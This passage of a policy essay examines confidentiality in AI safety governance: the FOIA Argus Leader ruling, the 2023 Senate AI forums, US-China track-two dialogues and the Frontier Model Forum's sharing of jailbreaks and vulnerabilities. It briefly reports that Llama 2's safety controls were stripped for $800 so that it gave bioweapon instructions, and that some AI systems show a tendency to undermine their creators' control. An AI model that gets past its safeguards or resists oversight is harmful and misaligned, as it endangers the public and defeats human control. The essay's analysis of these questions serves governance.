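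The Department of Justice (1993) reported in March of that year that the Supreme Court had declined to hear the case.

### Argus Leader

The Supreme Court interpreted the exemption in 2019, when it ruled six to three against the *Argus Leader*, a South Dakota newspaper that had asked the Department of Agriculture how much individual stores received in food stamps. According to SCOTUSblog's *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), the justices held that commercial information is confidential if its owner customarily and actually treats it as private and the government received it "under an assurance of privacy". The decision abolished the requirement to show substantial competitive harm, as Cleary Gottlieb noted in *Supreme Court Invalidates the Requirement to Show "Substantial Competitive Harm"* (2019).

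Justice Stephen Breyer, joined by Ginsburg and Sonia Sotomayor, dissented in part, because he thought an agency should still have to show some genuine harm. Ginsburg's 1992 dissent had quoted a 1980s opinion in which Breyer warned that officials and businesses would be tempted to "say 'confidential'" whenever the government needed information.

The Congressional Research Service, in *When Does the Government Have to Disclose Private Business Information* (2019), suggested that the broader exemption might make some companies more willing to supply information. But the D.C. Circuit had offered similar protection for volunteered information since 1992, so the larger change was for information that companies have to provide. Secrecy cannot make companies more willing to send what the law already requires, but it might make them more candid.

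An AI lab that reports a dangerous failure to a federal agency under a promise of confidentiality can therefore expect the agency to have a strong case for withholding the details. It is less clear that the agency's own rules and decisions count as a company's commercial information, and a 2026 FOIA suit seeks the US government's unpublished framework for reviewing AI models.

### What INPO had behind it

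INPO's supporters often recommend it as a model for other dangerous industries. Its success, so far as anyone can measure it, depended on conditions that a similar body for AI labs may lack.

INPO's confidential inspections depended most on a strong regulator. The NRC could close a plant, had inspectors on site, and could compel utilities to hand over what INPO told them. At Peach Bottom, INPO's private criticism led to the executives' removal only after the NRC had closed the plant. If AI labs inspected one another where no agency could stop a deployment, a critical report would embarrass a lab but would not be backed by the threat of regulatory action.

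Every nuclear utility belonged to INPO, so none could avoid scrutiny by staying out, and INPO could compare all the plants. The Frontier Model Forum includes only some AI developers. The insurer gave INPO's ratings a financial consequence, but this seems to have mattered less. Philadelphia Electric had arranged in 1984 for the insurer to receive its evaluations, but Pate's chronology records no action by the insurer before the shutdown.

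Utilities also risked less by being candid than AI labs do. In the 1980s most utilities held local monopolies, so one that admitted a mistake did not lose customers to the company that heard the admission. Labs compete for the same customers. They share some of the nuclear industry's vulnerability, because a disaster caused by one lab's model could bring restrictions on all of them. But a smaller failure may only send business to a rival.

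A body that only circulates its members' reports depends on what those members choose to disclose. INPO's inspectors watched people work and read maintenance records themselves, but they still missed the sleeping operators, who could behave differently while inspectors were in the room.

Finally, INPO left lobbying to other organizations. The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling contrasted this kind of separation with the oil industry, where the American Petroleum Institute both wrote safety standards and lobbied against regulation. Industry officials told the commission that the institute's standards had become the "lowest common denominator", which almost any operator could meet. An AI association that writes its members' safety practices and lobbies on their behalf would face the same conflict of interest.

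## The US Senate's closed AI forums of 2023

AI researchers held invitation-only meetings about the dangers of their work well before most politicians took an interest. In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, brought researchers from universities and companies to Puerto Rico. It kept reporters out and promised not to share anyone's remarks without permission, which is stricter than the Chatham House Rule it invoked. The meeting led to an open letter and a list of research priorities. Two years later, at Asilomar in California, the institute polled attendees on draft principles for AI development. It published the 23 that at least 90% of them supported, along with videos of many talks, but not the names of those who had opposed the drafts that failed. Nobody at these meetings had been elected, but in 2023 US senators adopted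 a similar format to prepare legislation.

### Who attended and who could speak

Chuck Schumer, a New York Democrat and then the Senate majority leader, argued that ordinary committee hearings were not enough for AI. With Democrat Martin Heinrich and Republicans Mike Rounds and Todd Young, he hosted nine "AI Insight Forums" between September 13 and December 6, 2023. Their subjects ranged from jobs and elections to national security and "doomsday scenarios". Fortune (2023) put the number of guests at 165.

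The 22 guests at the first session included Sam Altman of OpenAI, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Elon Musk, Bill Gates and Jack Clark, a cofounder of Anthropic. Union and civil rights leaders also attended, but about 60% of the guests were well-known figures from technology companies, according to *US Senate AI ‘Insight Forum’ Tracker* (Miller, 2023). Later guest lists were more balanced. Of the 108 guests at the first six sessions, 44 came from industry, nearly 40 from civil society and 14 from universities. The guest list for the last session, on national security, was again weighted toward industry, with two civil liberties groups and one union among the 21 guests.

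More than 60 senators came to the first session. Jalonick and O'Brien (2023) reported in *Chuck Schumer says he asked Musk, Gates and others* that each guest spoke for three minutes on a topic of their choice, and then Schumer and Rounds led a discussion. In the morning, when the chief executives were there, only the four hosts could question them. Axios (2023) reported beforehand that other senators would not be able to make remarks or ask questions. They could submit written questions, according to NBC News Clone's *Senators voice skepticism about Schumer's AI summit*, an unofficial copy of an NBC News story.

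The later sessions were less restrictive, but fewer senators went. VentureBeat reported that about 20 attended at least part of the second, and the third and fourth drew mostly staff. Miller lists only two senators besides the hosts for the eighth session, which covered catastrophic risks.

### The arguments for and against closing the doors

Schumer wanted the guests to talk to one another "while senators and our staffs and others just listen". The four hosts, who called themselves the Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group, later wrote that they had hoped for an "unvarnished discussion" in which experts could challenge each other. Before the first session, Rounds also argued that without cameras there would be less "grandstanding" and lawmakers would feel comfortable asking about a subject they might know little about. Most lawmakers could not ask questions aloud that morning, however, which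 weakens his second argument. The German Marshall Fund's *Taking Stock of the First AI Insight Forum* made a similar point, adding that prepared remarks from chief executives do little to help senators explore an issue.

Shortly before the first session, Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University and former White House adviser, told VentureBeat that holding the forums in private was a tradeoff. People can be more direct when they don't have to stick to their public talking points, he said, but "there's no accountability for what's said." He later spoke at the second forum.

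Elizabeth Warren, a Democratic senator from Massachusetts, thought this was a bad tradeoff. She attended the first session but called it a "terrible precedent" and told Raw Story, "The people of Massachusetts did not send me here not to ask questions." In the Washington Examiner's *Schumer AI forum draws ire of Big Tech foes in the Senate*, she objected that the format denied senators the chance to hold the companies accountable. Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, did not attend. He wanted the executives to testify under oath, or at least in public. The Center for AI and Digital Policy, an advocacy group, had already complained to Schumer in June about closed AI briefings for senators. It argued that if senators had identified risks from AI systems, they should record and publish them.

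These critics were objecting to two separate decisions by the first forum's hosts, to exclude the public and to stop most senators from asking questions. Congress's intelligence committees often question witnesses in private, so the public learns little, but legislators can still press for an answer and notice when they don't get one. In Bovens's terms, only four senators could act as an accountability forum that morning, because the others could only listen. The ban on questions probably reduced accountability more than the closed doors did, and it is harder to justify as a way to encourage candor. Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican who found the session surprisingly helpful, guessed that the ban was meant to spare the guests from being challenged.

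The Senate also didn't need to close the forums to get executives to attend. Altman had testified in public that spring, and Clément Delangue, who runs the AI company Hugging Face, had testified in June. Committees had held at least ten hearings on AI that year. The day before the first forum, a Senate subcommittee held another, whose transcript is public. The case for closing the forums therefore depends on whether the guests said something more useful in private.

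### What became public

The Senate tried to keep private only what the guests said and who said it, and it did so loosely. Schumer's office released his opening remarks. Musk told reporters outside that AI companies needed "a referee", while Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, declined to discuss specifics. Meta's prepared remarks for Zuckerberg reached the press, as did an excerpt from Liz Shuler, president of the AFL-CIO labor federation, who had criticized film studios with their chief lobbyist in the room. Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin of the Center for Humane Technology, which campaigns against harms from technology, recounted the session a week later on their podcast, Your Undivided Attention.

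Reporters got other details from anonymous sources. One, who withheld their name "due to the rules of the closed-door forum", described several executives' positions to the Associated Press (Jalonick and O'Brien, 2023, *Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and Bill Gates huddle for hours*). The leaks identified the speakers and protected the leakers, the reverse of the Chatham House Rule. An executive could therefore expect anything striking he said to be reported under his name, with no transcript to correct a mistaken account.

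For the later sessions, Schumer's office posted written statements from nearly all the guests. The working group's final report links to these statements but to none from the first session, which had the most powerful guests. Outsiders can quote the posted statements back at a company, although a company can prepare a written statement as carefully as public testimony.

The hosts published that report, a "roadmap" for AI policy, in May 2024. It recommended spending at least $32 billion a year on AI innovation outside defense. Its safety recommendations were mostly questions for Senate committees to consider, such as when the law should require tests of a model before release and whether a new center should pass information about AI risks between companies and the government. It also encouraged companies not to release systems that fall short of standards set by the industry itself.

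The roadmap's appendix names the guests and summarizes the sessions, but it attributes views only to groups such as "some participants" or "many participants". The Federal Reserve's minutes do the same, but the Fed later publishes transcripts, which the Senate made no commitment to do. The summaries tend to report agreement. For example, according to the appendix, every attendee at the second forum agreed that the government should fund AI research at least at the level a federal commission had proposed. Readers can compare this with the written statements, but they cannot find out how the hosts asked the question or whether anyone hesitated.

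Critics thought the closed process had shaped the result. Alondra Nelson, who led work on AI rights in the Biden White House, had spoken at the second forum. In a statement published by Tech Policy Press, she said that a "year-long, closed-door process" had produced a document stripped of corporate accountability and protections for fundamental rights. Advocacy groups including the AI Now Institute responded with a shadow report, *Put the Public in the Driver's Seat*, which set out the regulation they thought the roadmap should have proposed. The critics may be right about the industry's influence, but the roadmap may also have been cautious because it needed the support of two Republicans. One of them, Young, had said before the first session that he was taking part largely to keep Congress from acting too boldly.

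### Whether anyone said anything new

Most of the remarks that became public matched what the speakers or their companies were already saying openly. Arvind Krishna, IBM's chief executive, opposed licensing AI developers, and IBM already preferred rules for risky uses of AI. Zuckerberg defended releasing models for anyone to download, which Meta was already doing. When Schumer asked whether the government should have a role in regulating AI, every guest raised a hand. Schumer presented this as an important consensus, but the question was so broad that a company could say yes and still oppose every bill in Congress.

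In the Senate Democrats' *Majority Leader Schumer Delivers Remarks*, a transcript of his comments after the first session, Schumer says that "one person" had asked for $32 billion. That figure came from the 2021 final report of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence. Eric Schmidt, the former Google chief executive who had chaired the commission, was among the guests, but Schumer did not say who had made the request. The public therefore did not learn whether that person stood to gain from the public money.

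The sharpest exchange concerned Llama 2, a model that Meta had released for download. Harris said his team had needed only $800 and a few hours to remove its safety controls, after which it gave instructions for developing a biological weapon. Zuckerberg replied that anyone could find this information on the internet, two people told The Washington Post, whose story the Press Herald reprinted. Harris also criticized the model publicly, on his podcast. Zuckerberg's reply is the remark most likely to have been made only in private, and Meta declined to comment on it, but he was defending his company rather than admitting a failure. Most of the senators listening could not ask him whether Meta had tested for this before releasing the model.

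At the eighth forum, Schumer gave each of the 17 guests 30 seconds to state their "p(doom)", the probability they put on advanced AI ending in catastrophe, and their "p(hope)". The guests included Jared Kaplan of Anthropic and Aleksander Mądry of OpenAI. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who attended, told Miller that several people had answered zero, and that they were almost exactly those with a financial interest. Schumer said that some guests were less worried about catastrophe than he had expected, according to Axios' *What to know about the last Senate AI forums of this year* (2023). If any of those guests had sounded more alarmed in public, this would be good evidence that privacy changed what people said, and it might even mean that they exaggerated the danger in public. But neither Russell nor Schumer attached names to the answers, so outsiders cannot compare them with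 the guests' public statements.

Closing the forums may have improved their tone. Mark Surman, president of the Mozilla Foundation, expected the sixth forum to repeat the bitter public argument over openly released models and was surprised that it didn't. A week before the second forum, the investor Marc Andreessen had published a manifesto that seemed to equate regulating AI with murder. Yet Alexandra Reeve Givens of the Center for Democracy and Technology, who attended with him, found the disagreement over regulation visible but not insurmountable. Such calm can help negotiators, but it may partly reflect the format. People who have three minutes each and face few questions have little chance to argue, and Warren complained that there was "no bumping against each other".

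Speaking more freely did not always make participants more candid. Several people told Miller that the head of the facial recognition company Clearview AI got a notable amount of speaking time at the fourth forum, partly because the format was looser than a hearing. He reportedly used the time to describe his product's successes, such as helping Ukraine identify Russian soldiers.

None of these records shows a company disclosing a failure of its own model or a doubt about its own safety work. The records are incomplete and could have missed a quiet admission. But reporters were calling the guests after every session, and an AI executive admitting a dangerous flaw to senators would have been a much bigger story than the one about Llama 2, so it is more likely that nobody made such an admission. The guests had little reason to, since their rivals, critics and potential regulators were all listening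 and leaks were almost certain. The forums are therefore a poor test of whether strong confidentiality makes labs more candid, though they do suggest that excluding the public is not enough to make them so.

### Lunch at the G7

After the first session, Schumer told reporters that later ones could be open to the public, but all nine stayed private. Other governments have since given AI executives similar access. When France hosted the G7 summit at Évian in June 2026, it invited executives from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Salesforce, Mistral AI and several startups. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) calls the invitation unprecedented and reports that the leaders met technology executives at a working lunch to discuss regulation, networks and AI infrastructure.

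The summit produced nine declarations, including one on protecting children online, and the leaders also discussed sharing information about AI incidents. Their published texts did not mention the G7's framework for AI developers to report publicly on how they manage risks, although officials had updated it the month before. Tanner and colleagues list the lunch's topics but attribute no statement to any executive. They wrote their account as a briefing for a July dialogue among officials and experts, held under the Chatham House Rule, and the published summary of that dialogue names no speakers.

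## Unofficial international dialogues on AI safety

Experts from rival countries also discuss the dangers of AI without authority to negotiate for their governments. Diplomats call such talks track-two dialogues, or "track 1.5" if some officials take part in a private capacity. Chinese and Western groups held a dozen of them on AI between 2023 and September 2026, according to a column that Jewish World Review republished. Some groups published signed statements, others published recommendations without names, and one pair of meetings stayed secret until a newspaper reported it.

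### The Geneva talks

In July and October 2023, scientists and policy experts from OpenAI, Anthropic and the Canadian company Cohere met in Geneva with Chinese experts from Tsinghua University and other state-backed institutions. The Shaikh Group, a private mediation organization that specializes in the Middle East and North Africa, convened the talks. The Financial Times made them public in January 2024, relying largely on unnamed participants.

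One negotiator said the organizers had briefed American, British and Chinese officials beforehand, according to Il Sole 24 Ore's *Artificial intelligence, secret summit between US and Chinese companies*. Firstpost's *US-based AI companies like OpenAI, Anthropic have been secretly engaging* (2024) describes the governments as supporting the talks, but Cohen (2024), in *U.S. Firms Worked Covertly with Chinese Experts to Brainstorm AI Policy*, reports only that the White House was aware of the plans. Google DeepMind, which competes with all three labs, was also briefed but did not attend. The talks were therefore secret mainly from the press and the public.

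ByteDance, Tencent and Baidu, three of China's largest AI developers, did not take part in the talks, as Asia Business Daily's *Advanced Technology Hegemony War US-China AI Safety 'Secret Meeting'* notes. The Western labs therefore could not learn about failures in those companies' models from the people who built the models.

Participants told the Financial Times that they had discussed AI risks, including misinformation and threats to social cohesion, and how to encourage investment in safety research. They also explored technical cooperation and policy proposals, and planned further talks on how to make AI systems respect each society's laws and norms. One attendee said that nobody could set international safety standards without agreement among "this set of actors". If the participants had that much influence over rules for everyone else, the public had a strong interest in knowing who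 they were.

Only Salman Shaikh, the mediation group's founder, spoke about the talks under his own name, and he described their aims in general terms. The three labs and Tsinghua declined to comment, according to Firstpost. None of the press accounts mentions an agenda, a list of attendees or a written summary. Participants told the newspaper nothing about failures in the labs' own models. Someone may have admitted one during the talks, but outsiders cannot find out.

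The reports also differ on what the talks achieved. Cohen writes that they "had an impact" on discussions around the UN Security Council's meeting on AI in July 2023 and the UK's AI summit that November. Asia Business Daily reports only that participants exchanged views on proposals discussed at those events, while DailyAI writes that the talks "potentially" fed into them and concludes that little is known about the outcome. All three retell the same Financial Times story, and none identifies a decision or a passage in an official document that resulted from the Geneva talks.

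### Three dialogues that published more

The International Dialogues on AI Safety began in October 2023 near Oxford and continued in Beijing, Venice and Shanghai. The conveners of the first meeting included Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao, both winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest honor. Each meeting has produced a public statement, and the series' website, *International Dialogues on AI Safety*, lists signatories with their employers. The signatories include Zhang Peng, chief executive of the Chinese lab Zhipu AI; Li Hang, ByteDance's head of research; and Sam Bowman, a researcher at Anthropic. The website also shows when a signatory holds two positions, as with Tang Jie, a Tsinghua professor who is also Zhipu's chief scientist. Readers of the Geneva reports know only that Tsinghua sent experts and cannot tell whether any of those experts also worked for a lab.

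The signatures give outsiders someone to question. In March 2024 the Beijing statement called for a ban on developing AI systems that can improve or copy themselves autonomously, seek power or deceive their creators. Zhang signed it, so a reporter can ask him whether Zhipu has respected those limits. Bowman signed the Venice statement that September. According to the text in Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, it demanded that developers show their domestic authorities that their systems would stay within such limits. Bowman's signature does not commit Anthropic, but it lets outsiders compare the company's conduct with what one of its researchers thinks necessary.

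The statements don't show which proposals failed, who argued against them, or whether anyone attended but refused to sign. Supporting a rule for the whole industry is also much easier than admitting a failure at one's own company. The Shanghai statement of July 2025 does discuss failures. It warns that some AI systems already show an ability and a tendency to undermine their creators' control, and it presents examples and case studies. Readers can examine that evidence without knowing what anyone said at the meeting.

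The record of the Athens Roundtable, a conference on AI and the law, includes more of the argument but no names. The conference met in London on December 4, 2025. Its organizer, a nonprofit called The Future Society, held two closed sessions under the Chatham House Rule. In one, 36 experts from 12 countries discussed serious AI incidents. In the other, 76 from 16 countries discussed "red lines", or limits that AI should never cross. Both included people from frontier AI companies and national AI safety institutes. The organizers transcribed the discussions, anonymized them and analyzed them using a software platform.

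The resulting reports contain disagreements and some criticism of the companies. According to The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks*, some participants wanted strict bans to protect children from manipulation, while others feared that broad restrictions would violate children's freedom of expression. Participants also identified corporate lobbying and threats to withdraw services as major obstacles, and predicted that governments and labs would cite national security to escape limits. The Future Society's *Serious AI Incident Prevention & Preparedness* says that confidentiality clauses typically stop developers and their business customers from seeing each other's data, so nobody can trace the cause of an accident. It recommends that legislators make NDAs void when companies use them to stop people from reporting hazards to the authorities.

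Readers can judge these arguments on their merits but cannot tell how many participants agreed. The reports describe the recommendations as ideas that "gathered notable support", without full consensus. The reports don't attribute the prediction that labs would evade limits even to a type of organization, though it would matter a great deal if a lab employee had made it.

Readers must also trust the organizers' summary. The Future Society had helped launch a campaign for AI red lines less than three months before the red-lines session, where it asked participants to identify risks that should never be permitted. Any participants who doubted the idea of red lines were answering a question that assumed it. The report also mentions a European Commission investigation that opened in 2026, after the session, so the organizers evidently added material. Readers cannot always separate these additions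 from what participants said. Publishing the anonymized transcript, perhaps after a delay, would let others check the summary against it.

The third group published only its recommendations. The Center for Data Innovation, a technology policy think tank, posted a statement from a December 2024 workshop where international experts discussed the safety of open-source AI models, which anyone can download and modify. The workshop used the Chatham House Rule, and the statement gives no names, employers or nationalities. It also says that participants "may not agree with some or all parts", so no identifiable expert has endorsed any particular sentence.

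Most of the advice is uncontroversial, such as holding conferences in places where researchers can easily get visas. But the statement also advises researchers to focus on the "marginal" risks of open models, the danger they add to what already exists. Mark Zuckerberg had argued similarly at the Senate forum, replying that instructions for a biological weapon were already on the internet. Many independent researchers also think marginal risk is the right measure, but using it suits companies that release open models. Readers cannot find out whether any such company took part in the workshop, so they can only judge whether the advice seems sound, which they could do without knowing that experts wrote it.

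### Seven years of talks between Brookings and Tsinghua

The Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington, and Tsinghua have held a track-two dialogue on AI and national security for seven years. R. David Edelman, a former US official who takes part, discussed it with his colleague Ryan Hass in the Brookings podcast *From Geneva* (2026), just after appearing at a UN conference with his Chinese counterpart, Xiao Qian. *Topics for track IIs* (Guest and Williams, 2024) cites an interim report from Tsinghua that describes topics the group has discussed. Outsiders therefore know which institutions run the dialogue, some of the people involved and some of the topics, but the conversations remain private.

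Edelman said the dialogue rests on mutual interest and that the two governments do not trust each other. Officials rarely have time for 100 hours of discussion or a 50-page study, so outside experts can do this work. Participants can explore policies "in a safe way where governments have total deniability", and the governments can then adopt or ignore the ideas. Hass said some meetings seem to achieve nothing and others achieve a lot.

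Neither man named an idea from the talks that a government had adopted. Edelman's closest example of candor was that people in Beijing now admit that AI is developing faster than their government can keep up. He considered this significant, but did not say whether he had heard it in the closed dialogue or elsewhere.

Deniability helps officials consider ideas that would be unpopular at home, but it also removes much of the evidence outsiders need to judge whether the dialogue works. A government can use an idea from the talks without saying so, which means documented results would likely be lacking whether the dialogue was influential or useless.

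### Advice to organizers

Guest and colleagues wrote their guidance on confidentiality for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, another think tank. They relied on handbooks of track-two diplomacy and on earlier meetings of scientists, especially the Pugwash conferences, where researchers from both sides of the Cold War discussed nuclear arms control. They say they had limited experience of AI safety dialogues. One of them, Fynn Heide, also cofounded the Safe AI Forum, which supports the International Dialogues, so he has an interest in such talks succeeding.

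The guidance suggests hiding participants' names only from the public, on the grounds that hiding them from governments is neither possible nor desirable. The Geneva organizers seem to have followed the same principle. The guidance also expects Chinese participants to have closer ties to their government than the Americans do, and notes that this may limit what they can say. Secrecy from the public and the press may therefore do little for their candor if they are mainly worried about officials at home.

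According to the guidance, one reason to hide who made a proposal is that people may reject a good idea because of its source. During the Cold War, for example, President Lyndon Johnson's administration avoided the Pugwash scientists because it feared accusations of dealing with communists. But the source of a proposal can also be a good reason to examine it more closely. If a lab suggests a safety standard that its rivals would struggle to meet, a legislator needs to know that the suggestion came from a competitor. Singer (2026), in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, wants governments to draw on the labs' expertise "while being aware of companies' own interests", but governments can't account for those interests when a recommendation comes from unnamed experts. The guidance also advises organizers to seek nonpartisan funding, by which it mainly means money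 from foundations without strong ties to a political party or to a hawkish or dovish foreign policy. Such a funder could still have a commercial interest in the outcome.

Another risk is that the public or officials will see the talks as illegitimate, which could damage the participants' careers and discredit their safety concerns. Hiding the talks reduces this risk until someone reveals them. When the Geneva meetings became known, news outlets called them secret and covert in headlines, although the governments had known about them in advance. Announcing the meetings at the time, even without naming the participants, might have attracted less suspicion.

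Talks can also spread dangerous knowledge. Guest and Williams distinguish between spreading information on how to build more dangerous AI systems and revealing how capable a country's systems already are. The first can happen even in a conversation about safety, because some techniques that make a model easier to control also make it more useful. The second can happen when a participant reveals a secret to build trust, or mentions which research her company is investing in. If she admits that the AI running her country's power grid is easy to fool, a rival could attack it.

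They therefore recommend topics that are unlikely to reveal secrets, such as how to assess risks, which risks need international agreements, and which red lines developers should not cross. They also think experts can safely share technical details of some tests, including those of whether a model could evade human oversight. These limits are sensible for talks between rival powers, but they exclude many of the most useful admissions. A participant who avoids unpublished technical details can say that her company found testing difficult but may be unable to explain how its model failed. Confidentiality then mainly protects policy opinions, which many experts already express in public.

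### Whether the talks influenced governments

The guidance mentions one meeting with a clear effect on government, the 1975 conference at Asilomar, California, where biologists discussed the hazards of combining DNA from different organisms. The US National Institutes of Health and similar bodies in other countries adopted recommendations from the biologists' statement. The scientists had invited journalists, and Paul Berg, the main organizer, thought this kept people from dismissing the conference as "a secretive meeting of scientists". Guest and colleagues suspect that this kind of benefit usually matters less than the benefits of privacy. Asilomar was also an easier case because it did not try to build trust between hostile governments, but it shows that experts can influence policy with reporters present.

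Most of the evidence that AI dialogues have influenced governments comes from their participants and organizers. According to the *International Dialogues on AI Safety* website, scientists presented the Beijing and Shanghai statements to senior Chinese officials, and the officials in Beijing "expressed enthusiasm". The site does not name the officials or link the meetings to any later policy.

The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a foreign policy think tank, offers more independent evidence in its study of CnAISDA, China's counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes. It credits an internationally connected group of Chinese experts with developing the body. Unofficial dialogues may have helped such experts form their views and make contacts. But Carnegie places CnAISDA's creation after the UK's 2023 summit and the founding of the American and British institutes, which were official and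 publicly reported.

The first official talks between the US and China on AI, in May 2024, suggest that the unofficial ones had limited influence. The White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks* (2024) presents the official talks as a result of the November 2023 summit between Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping. Singer writes that the Americans brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while the Chinese sent foreign policy experts who wanted the US to lift its export controls. Hass called the meeting "shambolic". Track-two dialogues are supposed to help governments understand what the other side wants to discuss. By May 2024, the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue had been running for about five years and the other Geneva group had met at least twice, yet the two governments arrived with different agendas.

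Later in 2024 the United States and China agreed that humans should keep control over nuclear weapons. *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, from the newsletter AI Safety in China, credits the official talks in May. The Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue covered a similar subject and may have contributed, but Edelman and Hass did not claim so in their podcast.

A more plausible case of influence came in 2026. On May 12, just before President Donald Trump visited Beijing, Xiao Qian proposed several narrow forms of cooperation, including a way for the two countries to communicate about AI incidents. Trump and Xi agreed that week to start an official AI dialogue. On September 20, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed an incident alert system to Chinese officials in New York (Stanciuc, 2026, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*). Six days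 later, Xinhua announced that the two countries had agreed to set up a communication channel for AI incidents (*Urgent*, 2026).

The governments agreed to something that Xiao, a leading participant in the unofficial talks, had recommended four months earlier. But she made her proposal publicly, so officials could have read it without any closed dialogue. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University in Shanghai also called for incident reporting and crisis communication that week, and rival powers have used hotlines since the Cold War. The formal proposal came from the American side, and nothing published shows where Bessent got the idea. Singer, who convenes track-two dialogues himself, gives other reasons for the better prospects for official talks: China's growing investment in safety, and the Shanghai AI Lab's tests for extreme risks, whose results resembled Anthropic's, according to Anthropic cofounder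 Jack Clark.

Even some experts who favor unofficial contacts do not see them as a substitute for official ones. Brookings fellow Kyle Chan said at a Brookings event in October that it mattered to have a "green light from the top in China", according to China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026). Official approval may not be enough either. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* argues that an agreement between leaders produces "a channel rather than a process" unless there are agencies able to evaluate models, define thresholds and authorize action.

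The official talks have so far been less open than several of the unofficial ones. In 2024 the White House listed the agencies on each side, but China's commerce ministry said little about the AI talks held during trade negotiations in September 2026 beyond confirming that they had happened, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026) reports that Bessent has since said the dialogue will cover how to assess advanced models before release and how to keep them under human oversight. The next round was due in November, but as of November 17 neither government had said publicly who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Chan has suggested that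 the two sides begin with "selective sharing", which could include discussing incidents that are already public.

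## The Frontier Model Forum's information-sharing agreement

The Frontier Model Forum gives six large American AI developers a standing channel for warning one another about dangers in their models. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the nonprofit in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined later. Its founding mandate was to set up secure ways for companies, governments and others to share safety information. In March 2025, all its members signed a voluntary agreement to share such information with each other.

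According to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, the Forum spent the year before the signing working out the agreement's scope with its members' technical experts and lawyers. It also tried out some briefings, helping to notify researchers at the other companies after Anthropic published several jailbreaks (prompts that get past a model's safeguards) and OpenAI published reports on people misusing its models. Both labs had chosen to publish this material, so the briefings don't show that confidentiality made either of them more candid.

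Like INPO, the nuclear operators' institute, the Forum leaves lobbying to others. Its director, Chris Meserole, told a House subcommittee in June that the Forum has a policy against lobbying and that he would not advocate specific measures (*Testimony of Chris Meserole*, 2026). He did, however, ask for clearer guidance that would help his members, covering antitrust, export controls, and when the public could see information that companies volunteer to agencies.

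### What members may share

The agreement covers information about vulnerabilities, threats and capabilities of concern. Vulnerabilities are weaknesses that attackers can exploit, such as a jailbreak that makes a model help plan a cyberattack. Threats are attempts to break into models or manipulate them, so a member might share the network addresses that a hacking group is using. Capabilities of concern are models' dangerous skills. A member might report that its model gives useful help with making a biological weapon.

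News of a dangerous capability is the most commercially sensitive of these. If a lab warns that its unreleased model is unusually good at finding flaws in software, its rivals also learn that a strong product is on the way. The agreement therefore limits how recipients may use the information. The Frontier Model Forum's May brief, *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), lists nine permitted uses, including improving safeguards, designing safety tests and preparing for incidents. A rival could use the warning to build a better test for hacking skills, but not to bring forward its own release. A breach of this limit would be hard to prove, because an executive who has heard about a competitor's model cannot forget it when planning her own.

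In June 2026, the Frontier Model Forum's page *FMF Information Sharing* listed three documents about the channel: the announcement, the May brief, and a February progress update titled *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*. The table shows how much they reveal.

| Question | Public answer |
|---|---|
| Who may submit information? | Member companies |
| Who receives it? | Member companies. The documents do not say whether all six get every item or learn who sent it |
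| What have members shared? | Security vulnerabilities, "jailbreak repositories" and "enhanced safety protocols" |
| How many items, and from which members? | Not stated |
| What did recipients fix? | "Concrete safety and security improvements", with no example |
| What did members decide not to share? | Not stated |
| What may the Forum pass to governments? | Not stated. It is exploring "appropriate" sharing with them |
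| What happens to a member that misuses information? | Not stated |

The update also reports that the Forum has used the shared information to develop guidance and test data for "dual-use" prompts, which could help either a legitimate researcher or an attacker. The Forum planned to try sharing information with companies outside its membership, starting with other frontier developers. Just Security notes that neither SpaceXAI nor any startup is a member. A warning can therefore currently miss several companies whose models may have the same flaw.

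Readers can't tell from these documents how candid the members are. A jailbreak repository is a collection of known jailbreaks, many of which circulate on the internet. The update would be equally accurate whether the members had exchanged 500 prompts copied from public websites or five known only to the sender, but only the second exchange would require a lab to disclose something that wasn't already public. INPO sent its own inspectors into plants to look for problems, but the Forum's documents describe no inspections or outside auditor, so only the members can check the claim that sharing has made their models safer.

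The Forum could publish more without helping attackers. In November 2026 it proposed a severity rating for jailbreaks, modeled on the scores that security researchers give to software flaws. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that the rating reflects how much a jailbreak lets an attacker do, how widely it works and how easy it is to use. The Forum could use these ratings to report each year how many severe jailbreaks its members exchanged and how many the recipients fixed.

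### Which exchanges antitrust law allows

Members' lawyers kept the agreement narrow partly because of antitrust law. Under the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, courts judge most agreements between competitors by the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits for competition against the harms. But they treat a few kinds, including agreements to fix prices or limit output, as illegal "per se", regardless of justification.

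Rivals may generally exchange information if doing so does not weaken competition. Sharing a jailbreak is fairly safe, because the recipient can use it to improve its product and both companies remain free to compete. Sharing future prices or release dates is much riskier, because competitors who know each other's plans can coordinate without explicitly agreeing to.

A lab can probably tell five rivals about a jailbreak that makes its model help hackers without breaking antitrust law. If it adds that it will delay its next model until March to fix the problem, it has also revealed a release date. If the rivals reply that they will wait too, a court may treat the exchange as an agreement to limit output.

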